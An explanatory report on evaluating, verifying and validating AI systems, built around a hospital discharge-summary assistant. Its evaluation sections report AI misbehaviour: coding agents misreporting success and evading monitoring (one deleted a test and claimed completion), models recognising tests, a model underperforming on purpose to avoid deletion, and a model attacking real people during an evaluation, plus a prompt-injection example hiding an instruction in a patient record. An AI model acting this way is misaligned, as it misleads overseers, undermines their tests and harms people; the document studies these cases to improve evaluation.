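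A clean run of 1,000 drafts thus puts the 95% upper bound at about 0.3%, or 30 wrong doses in 10,000 summaries. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 clean trials, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000. These figures use one-sided bounds. The two-sided interval the hospital used for its earlier test is stricter and would need about 37,000 clean trials.

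A hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year does not produce 30,000 discharge summaries in that time, and testing on near-copies of the same stays would not make up the difference. Ordinary repeated testing soon becomes impractical for harms that must be much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Evaluators can concentrate on situations where failure is more likely, but they then need a separate estimate of how common those situations are. Developers can also change the product so that less depends on an error rate nobody can measure.

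### Reporting and the international guidance

Readers can check sampling, scoring and statistics only if the evaluators describe them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. A report on the discharge assistant would need to include at least the assistant's version and settings, the source of the test cases, the definition of an error, the number of drafts, the interval, and the wards and hazards that the test left out.

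The Canadian advice belongs to a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first best-practice guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), appeared in July, at the time of a members' meeting in Seoul that the UK AISI attended. The document covers automated evaluations of language models, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines as repeatable tests that score individual items without direct human judgement, often using another language model. The network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models on behalf of governments and businesses.

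It covers a script that compares thousands of doses with the record, but not two pharmacists reading the drafts and deciding what could hurt a patient. Another post in the series, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), points out that much evaluation research has focused on models, although people use finished applications.

Reporting is hardest for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by taking many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) note in *Transect* that the record of one agent test can run to hundreds of pages. Evaluators increasingly use language models to read these records, and two teams could reach different conclusions from the same run because they chose different models or asked them different questions. *Transect* presents software that places events and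 a model's labels for them on a timeline, where a reviewer can trace each label back to the steps behind it. The researchers tried it on an evaluation of AI research work in which the agents produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The timeline showed that the agents did a great deal of operational work and manuscript writing but made little sustained effort to form hypotheses, which a score for the finished paper might not have revealed.

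### Construct validity

A test has poor construct validity if it measures something other than the property its evaluators named, which can happen even when they sample well, score accurately and report everything. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly, so they need several kinds of evidence that a test measures them. One is whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the property. Another is whether scores predict later performance in real settings. For the latter, the hospital could check whether the wards where the assistant made the most errors in testing were also those where pharmacists later found the most wrong doses in signed letters.

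Correlations between tests provide further evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics benchmarks as an example. If they all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which is called convergent validity. The scores should also separate mathematics from other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. If a mathematics benchmark correlated as strongly with a history quiz as with other mathematics benchmarks, it might mostly be measuring something general, such as how well a model follows instructions.

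The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model, which treats an AI model's score on a benchmark as the model's unobserved ability multiplied by a "loading", plus an error particular to that benchmark. A high loading means the score depends strongly on the shared ability. Researchers estimate the loadings from the scores of many models on many benchmarks. They still have to argue that the shared factor is mathematical reasoning, because several benchmarks can agree while sharing a flaw, such as questions that leaked into training data.

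Of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Comparisons with similar benchmarks appeared in 35.2% of the articles, with human performance in 32.4% and with a more realistic setting in 31.2%. These figures describe benchmarks in research papers up to 2024, and only 8.1% of those concerned alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The tests that companies and governments now use to make decisions could be better or worse. A regulator using a benchmark score as a legal threshold would still have good reason to ask for evidence of validity first, since nearly half of the benchmarks came without any.

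### Six approaches to evaluation

Much of the disagreement about what makes a good evaluation comes from evaluators asking different questions. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) surveys more than 125 papers and sorts them into six "paradigms", groups of studies with similar aims, methods and assumptions. A few papers belong to more than one group.

| Paradigm | What evaluators want to find out | Papers | Share |
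|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Which system does better on the same tasks? | 72 | 57% |
| Exploratory | Does a hypothesis about the system's behaviour hold up? | 18 | 14% |
| Construct-oriented | How much of an underlying ability does the system have? | 15 | 12% |
| Evals | Can the system behave in harmful ways? | 13 | 10% |
| TEVV | Does the system stay within defined limits of safety or reliability? | 10 | 7.9% |
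| Real-world impact | What changes when people use the system? | 4 | 3.2% |

Burden and colleagues conclude that TEVV is among the least represented paradigms in recent AI venues. They use the term more narrowly than NIST does, for work that draws on formal software verification and aims to guarantee, or at least bound, a system's performance. The systems are often self-driving cars or others that act in a physical environment. All six rows contain some form of testing or evaluation in NIST's sense, so the 7.9% understates how much researchers test AI. Most of the papers compare systems, while few offer assurance about one system's limits and fewer still observe its effects on people.

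The survey team chose papers for variety and concentrated on recent work, so their percentages are not estimates for the whole field. They warn that benchmarking may be overrepresented. They attribute the shortage of TEVV work to the difficulty of giving guarantees, which requires a deep understanding of how a system works. That understanding is often lacking for general-purpose models. This explanation does not depend on the exact percentages.

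Burden and colleagues also found that the EU AI Act uses "evaluation" for two purposes. Under Article 51, evaluation helps establish whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", while Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate them to identify and reduce systemic risks. A benchmark may suit the first purpose, but finding unknown risks requires people to search for them.

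### Benchmarks, red teaming, uplift studies and field studies

A benchmark gives every system the same tasks, so its results are good evidence of which system does better on them. It is also easy to repeat after an update. Public benchmarks let outsiders check a developer's results, but once developers start optimising for the score, it becomes a less reliable measure of performance (Goodhart's law). The hospital could use a benchmark to shortlist vendors.

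Red teams deliberately try to make the system fail. A single success shows that the failure is possible, and the developers can usually study and fix it. For example, a red team might get the discharge assistant to leave out an allergy by hiding an instruction in the record it summarises. A random sample of past stays would almost certainly never have revealed this failure. But attackers choose each attempt using what they learned from the last, so the attempts are neither independent nor typical of ordinary use, and the rule of three does not apply. If 3,000 attacks fail, the hospital cannot conclude that fewer than 1 in 1,000 future attacks will succeed, because the next attacker may have a better idea.

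An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task when they have access to an AI system. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the system and compare how many in each group succeed. They can use such a study to estimate a benefit, such as faster programming, or a danger, such as help with steps towards a biological weapon. For the dangerous case, they would substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills.

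Such studies need many people. Suppose that 12 of 40 volunteers succeed with AI and 8 of 40 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but its standard error is 9.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −9 to +29 points. The result is compatible with AI giving no help and with AI more than doubling the success rate. A developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift", but a regulator would be wrong to take that as evidence of safety.

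RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, which covers both uplift studies and benchmarks, separates two further problems. Internal validity is whether the AI system caused the observed difference, which becomes doubtful if volunteers in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot. External validity is whether the result holds for other people and settings. For example, results from students working for an afternoon may not predict what a determined group could do with months to spare. The suggestions are also meant to make evaluations reproducible, and they cover each stage from design through implementation and execution to documentation.

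Official US guidance on these studies is at an early stage. NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026, SP 2400-801) as an initial public draft on 24 November 2026, with public comment open until 22 February 2027. Developers therefore cannot yet cite a settled US method when they report an uplift result.

Field studies examine what happens when people use a system for their own purposes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analyzed 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and made severe attempts to evade monitoring in about as many. One agent that was asked to convert a set of tests deleted a test it could not convert, then reported the conversion as complete.

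If the sessions were independent, the standard error on 2% would be about 0.15 percentage points. Sessions from the same developer or project probably resemble each other, which would make the true uncertainty larger. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the traffic of Transluce, the independent non-profit research lab where the team works, and programmers elsewhere may use agents differently. Still, unlike benchmark runs, these sessions involved real work for real users.

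Observation alone seldom shows whether people are better off with an AI system than without it. The Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* presents case studies of organizations that ask whether a tool works as intended, whether people engage with it and whether it improves their outcomes. Measuring the effect on outcomes usually requires a comparison group. Field evidence also tends to arrive after people have begun to rely on the tool.

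### When a model recognises a test

All of these methods except field studies observe the system under conditions that evaluators have arranged. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise such conditions "evaluation awareness". A model may show this awareness in the text it writes while working through a problem, or only in its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes it from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it treats the situation as a test. If a model were perfectly invariant, its awareness would not affect the results of an evaluation.

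The concern is greatest for alignment evaluations, where evaluators want to know what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity to misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute puts a model to work as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and looks for attempts to sabotage safety research. The institute also measures whether the model tends, without prompting, to treat the scenario as an evaluation, and whether it can tell evaluation from real use. An earlier round found no sabotage by any of the tested models, but UK AISI noted that, when asked, models could still reliably distinguish its alignment evaluations from harmless deployment data.

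On 2 December 2026, UK AISI published newer results from its pre-deployment testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One test involved Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the US company Anthropic. The institute found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

In this test, the model raised the possibility that it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. This does not show that it was certain in all of those runs, since a model can raise the possibility and then dismiss it. Nor does it show that the model behaved better than it would have in real use. Judging how well the model told tests from real work would also require knowing how often it raises the possibility during ordinary tasks. Because the figure comes from one test of one model, it does not support conclusions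 about a benchmark of medical questions or the hospital's dose check.

A low count would not have been reassuring either, because a model can recognize an evaluation without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Evaluators who read only what the models wrote would have concluded that awareness had fallen, when it had risen.

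For its own measurement of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an automated investigator examine the model's internal activity in transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A rating of 6 or more meant that the awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% and the 96% measure different things, so they do not conflict. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's choices, which readers need to adjust the audit results.

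Experiments can provide such an estimate. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being evaluated and decreased when they added it. An ordinary test would have made behaviour look better than it was, at least for the models in those experiments. Awareness can also distort tests of ability if a model underperforms on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

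A security incident at UK AISI in July 2026 is a warning to developers against using the same reasoning to excuse bad results on the grounds that the model knew nothing was real. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the test as a simulation.

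In governance, a failed alignment evaluation should count for more than a passed one, and running more trials does not remove this difference. The rule of three turns 30,000 clean runs into an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate only if the runs resemble real use, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test breaks that assumption in every run. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

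Test recognition is probably a smaller problem for narrow products. A hospital has little reason to think that its assistant copies doses more carefully when it recognises a test. To check, the hospital can have pharmacists audit a sample of drafts from routine use and compare the error rate with the one found in testing. For an alignment evaluation, a regulator could ask the developer to run the same scenarios with and without signs that they are tests, and to report the difference in behaviour alongside the pass rate.

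## Verification: checking a system against its specification

Verifiers have less to decide than most evaluators because the specification already defines success, but they must still choose how much assurance they want. A reviewer who finds no fault in the discharge assistant's design can give the hospital an informed opinion, while a mathematical proof can rule out a fault for every input it covers. Stronger assurance usually takes more work and requires a more exact specification, and the strongest forms are mostly unattainable for large AI models.

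### Five ways to check a requirement

| Method | What the verifier needs | What the verifier gets |
|---|---|---|
| Review of documents and code | The specification, design documents and source code, and people able to judge them | An expert opinion on whether the design meets the requirement |
| Tests traced to requirements | A numbered list of requirements, with test cases and expected results for each | A pass or fail for each requirement on the chosen cases |
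| Statistical check against a threshold | A maximum failure rate, a confidence level and a representative sample | Evidence that the failure rate is below the maximum, with a known risk of error |
| Runtime check | A rule that software can apply to every output, and a fallback for outputs that fail | Assurance that every released output passed the rule |
| Formal proof | A mathematical statement of the requirement and a mathematical model of the system | Certainty for every input covered, provided the model matches the real system |

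The table lists methods roughly from the weakest guarantee to the strongest, but the weaker methods find mistakes that the stronger ones miss. For example, a reviewer might notice that one requirement limits the discharge summary to a page while another demands a full history of every medicine. Testing the finished product would not show that conflict as clearly. Reviewers can also read the code that fetches the patient's record, but they cannot read a language model in the same way because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training.

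Engineers who trace tests to requirements document each requirement's tests and their results. For the rule that doses match the record, the tests might include a dose in micrograms, a drug taken at two different strengths, and a drug with no recorded dose. This documentation lets readers spot requirements that have no test, but the results cover only the cases that someone thought of.

A statistical check lets the hospital make a claim about cases it did not test, but a good product may fail if the sample is small. Under the stricter of the hospital's two rules, the whole 95% interval for the error rate must lie below 1%. With 1,000 drafts, the assistant passes only if it makes three errors or fewer. If its true error rate were 0.4%, it would fail about 57% of the time. With 2,000 drafts, the limit rises to 11 errors, and the same assistant would fail about 11% of the time. A vendor confident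 in its product therefore has a reason to pay for the larger test.

In a runtime check, by contrast, software examines each output before anyone uses it. Suppose the assistant writes a wrong dose in 40 of 10,000 drafts and a checking program catches all but two of them. If the program also flags 1% of the correct drafts, doctors will see about 100 false alarms alongside the 38 correct warnings, and some will start to dismiss the warnings.

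### Proving a property of a small network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property. For a neural network, engineers usually specify a region of inputs and a condition the output must meet everywhere in that region. For example, a camera system might have to keep recognising a stop sign when the brightness of any pixel shifts slightly. The region contains too many images to test one by one, so engineers have to reason about all of them together.

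A network small enough to check by hand shows how to do this. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2). ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. The output is y = h2 − h1. The requirement is that y stay above 0.5 whenever both inputs are close to 0.5.

The simplest method replaces each number with the range of values it could take, then carries those ranges through the network.

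| Quantity | Inputs within 0.1 of 0.5 | Inputs within 0.2 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| x1 − x2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| h1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| h2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| y = h2 − h1 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.4 |

If the inputs vary by at most 0.1, y is at least 0.6, which proves that the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. If they can vary by up to 0.2, the lower bound on y falls to 0.2, which is too low to show whether the requirement holds.

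The requirement does hold in the wider region, where the true minimum of y is 0.6. The bound is too low because the method subtracts the largest possible h1 from the smallest possible h2, although no single input produces both. When both inputs are 0.3, h2 is at its smallest but h1 is zero, so y is 0.6. When x1 is 0.7 and x2 is 0.3, h1 is at its largest but h2 is 1.0, so y is again 0.6.

Interval bounds are sound, meaning that any property an engineer proves with them is true. They are also incomplete, meaning that an engineer can't prove every true property with them. An inconclusive result therefore leaves open whether the network has a fault. If the requirement had been that y stay above 0.7, the engineer would have computed the same range of 0.2 to 1.4, and the network would have violated the requirement. To show the violation, the engineer would have needed a counterexample, a specific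 input that breaks the rule, such as 0.3 for both x1 and x2.

Engineers can tighten the bounds by tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs. In the wider region, h1 is never more than 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.2, a straight line that lies on or above the ReLU curve. Substituting this into the formula for y gives a lower bound of 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.2. This is at least 0.4, which is twice the interval bound but still below 0.5.

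An exact method splits the problem into cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h1 equals x1 − x2 and y equals 2x2, which is at least 0.6. If x1 is smaller than x2, then h1 is zero and y equals x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.6. These cases cover the whole region, so the requirement holds. This method is complete, meaning that given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. But it can take too long, because each additional neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, and thirty such neurons could produce more than a billion.

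### From Reluplex to networks with millions of parameters

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an exact method that puts off splitting a neuron into cases until the calculation requires it. They also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. They tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The first proofs took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

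ACAS Xu is now a standard exercise in VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run teams' verification tools on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem. Across the main track, the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, within the time limits. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The best tools combine straight-line bounds with case splitting, as in the example above, and run many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

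The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, in an image classifier called VGGNet16. But the 94% is a poor guide to how large a network engineers can verify, because VGGNet16 accounted for only 18 problems, some of which altered a single pixel, while nearly a third of the main track concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. One benchmark tested vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but its two networks had at most 76,000 parameters. Some larger image-generating networks also contained transformers, but their problems varied only five inputs. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times larger than VGGNet16, and many commercial models are larger still.

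Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that classified 83.5% of a test set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A developer who advertises a "provably robust" classifier should therefore state how large a change the proofs allow for and what share of images they cover.

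Verification tools are software and can have bugs. The competition organisers recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a counterexample, compared with one from the winner. They deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one. They also include problems with known answers to catch tools that claim to have proved false statements. In the longer term, they want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. An assessor who receives a verification report today should at least ask which tool produced it and how others have tested that tool.

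Rounding causes another problem. Many tools reason about exact numbers, whereas computers round them, and different chips or software versions may round differently. The organisers ran each counterexample in a fixed software environment, but they acknowledge that borderline results may still depend on such details. In the small network above, the proved minimum of 0.6 is far enough above 0.5 that rounding is unlikely to change the result, but it could if the proved minimum were 0.5000001.

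ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust, for example that small changes to an input do not change the classification. The standard gives developers and assessors a common procedure, but they still have to decide which inputs and disturbances matter for the product. A proof that a camera system tolerates slight changes in brightness would not help much if its main problem were mud on the lens.

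### Why large models resist proof

NIST says in its outline that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable". It adds that for many systems built on large language models, evaluators probably cannot establish some characteristics with complete certainty. Size is part of the reason, because bounds tend to loosen from layer to layer and the number of cases to check can grow exponentially.

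To prove that a model handles similar inputs similarly, an engineer must first specify what "similar" means, and faster computers would not solve that problem. For images, the engineer can limit how far each pixel may change, but no one has a mathematical definition of similarity that covers ordinary language. Changing "0.5 g" to "5 g" removes only two characters but multiplies the dose by ten, while a doctor can rewrite an entire sentence without changing its meaning.

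Requirements on the output are often even harder to specify. Nobody can write a full specification of "helpful", because what helps depends on who is asking and why. "Fair" has several precise definitions, but they conflict. Suppose 40 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants hold a licence that a job requires. A system that selects every licence holder treats equally qualified people alike but selects men at twice the rate of women. To select both groups at the same rate, it would have to turn down qualified men or accept unqualified women. An engineer could verify a small model against either rule, but choosing the rule is a legal and moral decision.

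Researchers can sometimes get around the difficulty by proving something about a smaller component. In the VNN-COMP sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a tiny network classifies the list. One task is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Each question has a set of generated rewordings, and the benchmark defines the smallest box that contains all their lists. A verifier then tries to prove that the tiny network classifies every list in the box correctly. A successful proof covers all the generated rewordings, but it does not cover a phrasing whose list falls outside the box.

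### Verifying the software around a model

The hospital may not need a proof about the language model in its discharge assistant if it can limit what the model can do. Suppose the model writes a placeholder wherever a dose belongs, and a short conventional program fills in the number from the record. Engineers can then verify the program by proving that it always copies the dose of the named drug from the right patient's record. That proof would hold whatever the model does, as long as the model has no other way to put a dose into the draft.

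Permissions work similarly. In an earlier example, an attacker hid an instruction in a patient's record. If the software gives the assistant only read access to that record, the model cannot fetch another patient's details, even if it follows the instruction. Engineers can test or prove the access rules without predicting what the model will write. They could also verify that the assistant cannot send a letter before a doctor has signed it.

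These limits protect only against failures that ordinary software can recognise or block. A permission rule cannot ensure that the summary mentions the most important finding, and a dose check cannot detect a misleading sentence about why a doctor stopped a drug. Tighter limits also make a system less useful. An assistant that can only fill in a fixed form is easy to verify, but the hospital may have bought a language model because it writes more flexible letters. This trade-off is harder for developers of agents that browse the web and run their own code.

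### AI-written proofs of ordinary software

Proofs about conventional software used to take specialists years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Its developers spent about three person-years and wrote 42,000 lines of proof to show that the translation is correct. Few companies could justify that much work for a hospital document system.

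AI has sharply reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. They started from existing "fuzz tests", in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the team turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal property. Claude then wrote proofs that the program would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test can only sample them.

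Claude's proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). No human could review that much text, but none needs to, because a small, trusted part of a program called Rocq checks every step, and a mistake by Claude would make the check fail. The search for proofs also exposed several hundred bugs that earlier fuzz testing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression method, conforms to its published specification.

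The guarantees have limits. The team modelled each program as running alone, in a single thread, with fixed memory, on a RISC-V processor. They covered 239 specified entry points into the libraries, so a bug could still exist elsewhere. Where a proof required a code change, it applies only to the repaired version and does not cover a hospital still running the old one. Other engineers are extending the approach to more common machines. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family found in many servers and personal computers. The proof covers the finished machine code, so its users do not have to trust the compiler that produced that code.

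A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults that break a program's implicit rules but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, the hospital's dose program could run smoothly while looking up the wrong patient and putting people in danger. To rule this out, someone must explicitly state the rule that the program looks up the right patient, and also prove that the program follows it.

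Much of the human work has therefore moved from writing proofs to writing specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own specification and model of the software. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but an independent example also shows the importance of the specification. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a team formalising a cryptography paper found that preparing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than proving the theorems. People had to compare every line with the paper, and they spent most of their time making Claude's definitions readable enough to check.

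Errors can also enter through parts that the proof assumes are correct. Symbolic Software (2026), in a polemical post about a cryptographic library marketed as formally verified, describes how a bug in an internal component caused the library to produce wrong outputs. The vendor could accurately say that the fault was in a lower layer, but this made no difference to users. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to building structured arguments that a system is safe, calls for a sound proof and for checks that the verified model corresponds to the implemented system and that readers can trace the assumptions.

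### Guaranteed safe AI

The libraries in the Anthropic and Theorem project are ordinary software, and the proofs don't cover how Claude itself behaves. Some researchers want to extend such guarantees to advanced AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose doing this with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof may instead establish a limit on the probability of harm.

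The proposal is most plausible where scientists already have good models. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks that predict settings for a power grid, and the verifier has to show that these settings never violate the grid's limits by more than a stated tolerance. Engineers know the equations for power flow and can measure the relevant quantities. For the discharge assistant, a comparable world model would have to predict how family doctors read letters, which patients take their medicines and how each patient's body responds.

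Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for an AI system that acts freely among people. A proof based on an inaccurate model could give false confidence just when the system meets a situation its designers did not foresee. They also note that chip designers have devoted enormous effort to verification, even though correct behaviour is far easier to define for a chip than for an AI system. Critics expect developers of advanced AI to keep relying mainly on testing.

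Supporters can reply that a guarantee can be useful without covering everything. An AI system that nobody can verify might design a controller for a power grid, and engineers would then need to verify only the controller. Supporters can also argue that AI will reduce the work the mathematics requires, and the October 2026 project is strong evidence for that. But the project supports the proposal's third part much more than the other two. Claude proved properties derived from tests that programmers had already written, on a machine whose behaviour engineers could describe exactly. Neither condition holds for most of the harms that worry AI regulators.

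### What verification adds to governance

Verification gives a regulator or buyer a traceable record of whether a system meets a stated requirement. For the discharge assistant, the record could identify the dose requirement, the software version, the verification method, the assumptions and the result. If a patient later received a wrong dose, investigators could use the record to find out whether the vendor had broken the requirement, an assumption had failed, or nobody had written a requirement for that situation. A general assurance that the vendor follows good practice would help them much less.

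Buyers can ask for this evidence without a new law. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) proposes that US agencies require suppliers to state which constraints they checked, how, and with what uncertainty. Taylor helped set up NIST's AI safety work in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. Suppliers could meet this requirement with statistical checks as well as proofs, which matters because few could prove much about the model itself.

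Exactly what was proved matters more than the label "formally verified". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people use the term for many different things. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, examines a case where this mattered, involving software for proving that a computer program ran correctly. The developers of SP1 Hypercube announced an effort to verify "all of the core" components of one kind, while Gunton describes the result as strong security properties for certain parts. A buyer who read only the announcement could easily have expected more protection than the proofs gave.

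A system can be proved to meet an exact requirement that is still the wrong one. The hospital's specification requires every dose in the draft to match the record. An assistant that left out all the doses would meet that requirement, because a draft with no doses contains no mismatches. The hospital could prevent this by also requiring the draft to list every current medicine with its dose. The assistant might then meet both requirements and still mislead the family doctor because the record was out of date, as in the blood thinner example.

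## Validation: finding out whether a system suits its intended use

To validate the discharge assistant, a hospital has to learn whether doctors on its own wards send out safer letters when they use it. This takes more effort than comparing drafts with records, so validators usually work in stages and begin with the easiest ones, any of which may show that the product is unsuitable.

### From a stated use to a controlled trial

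The hospital begins by writing down the intended use. "Helps with discharge paperwork" is too vague for any result to contradict. A usable statement would be that the assistant drafts summaries from the electronic record for adults leaving medical and surgical wards, and that a hospital doctor edits and signs each one on the day of discharge. This statement excludes children's wards and points to a foreseeable misuse, in which a busy doctor signs a summary without reading it.

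Next, the hospital chooses outcomes that matter in that setting. It might time how long doctors spend on each letter and count the medication errors in signed letters, including only those a pharmacist thinks could cause harm. Doses that match the record are easier to count, but the patient is at risk only from what the signed letter contains.

The hospital then tests the assistant on its own past patients. This is called external validation if the patients come from a place or period that the developer did not use. In internal validation, the developer tests on a held-back part of its own data. External results are often worse, because a model can learn patterns specific to the hospitals in its training data. If those hospitals recorded insulin in the medication list but this hospital's doctors record it in free-text notes, the assistant may leave it out.

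Past records are an imperfect test because they are complete, whereas half the final entries may still be missing on the morning of a discharge. The hospital can find out how much this matters with a silent run, in which the assistant drafts a summary for every patient who leaves but no doctor sees the drafts. Pharmacists later compare the drafts with the letters that doctors wrote in the usual way. A silent run puts no patient at risk, but the hospital doesn't learn how doctors would react to the drafts.

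Only a trial with real users can supply that. Suppose pharmacists find a potentially harmful error in 8% of the letters that doctors write unaided, and the hospital would buy the assistant if it cut that to 5%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting such a drop, at the 5% significance level, needs about 1,060 letters in each group. The hospital would do better to randomise doctors than individual letters, because a doctor who has seen the assistant's drafts may write differently without it, which would blur the comparison. But letters by the same doctor resemble each other, so the earlier correction for grouped test items applies. If each doctor contributes 20 letters and ρ is 0.05, the correction multiplies the required sample size by 1.95, and each group needs about 2,060 letters from just over 100 doctors.

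Few hospitals could manage that alone, but several similar hospitals could share a trial. For a product that can do little harm, a silent run and a few weeks of close observation may be enough.

### What a developer cannot find out alone

The vendor could carry out some of these steps itself, for instance by hiring doctors to use the assistant on a mock ward, although it has an interest in the outcome. It would learn whether the screen is confusing, but not how the assistant performs with this hospital's staff and records. NIST warns that systems that appear to work well in one evaluation may perform differently in deployment, where people and organisations interact with them differently.

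The hospital can't validate the system alone either, because it needs the vendor to disclose which hospitals' data the model was trained on, which patients it works poorly for, and what each update changes.

### How a change of setting alters an alert

An accurate product can become a nuisance in a new setting even if the product itself doesn't change. For example, an alert might have a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it goes off for 80% of patients who have a condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it stays quiet for 90% of those who don't. Its developer tests it in a unit where 20% of patients have the condition, and a hospital then installs it on general wards, where 2% do.

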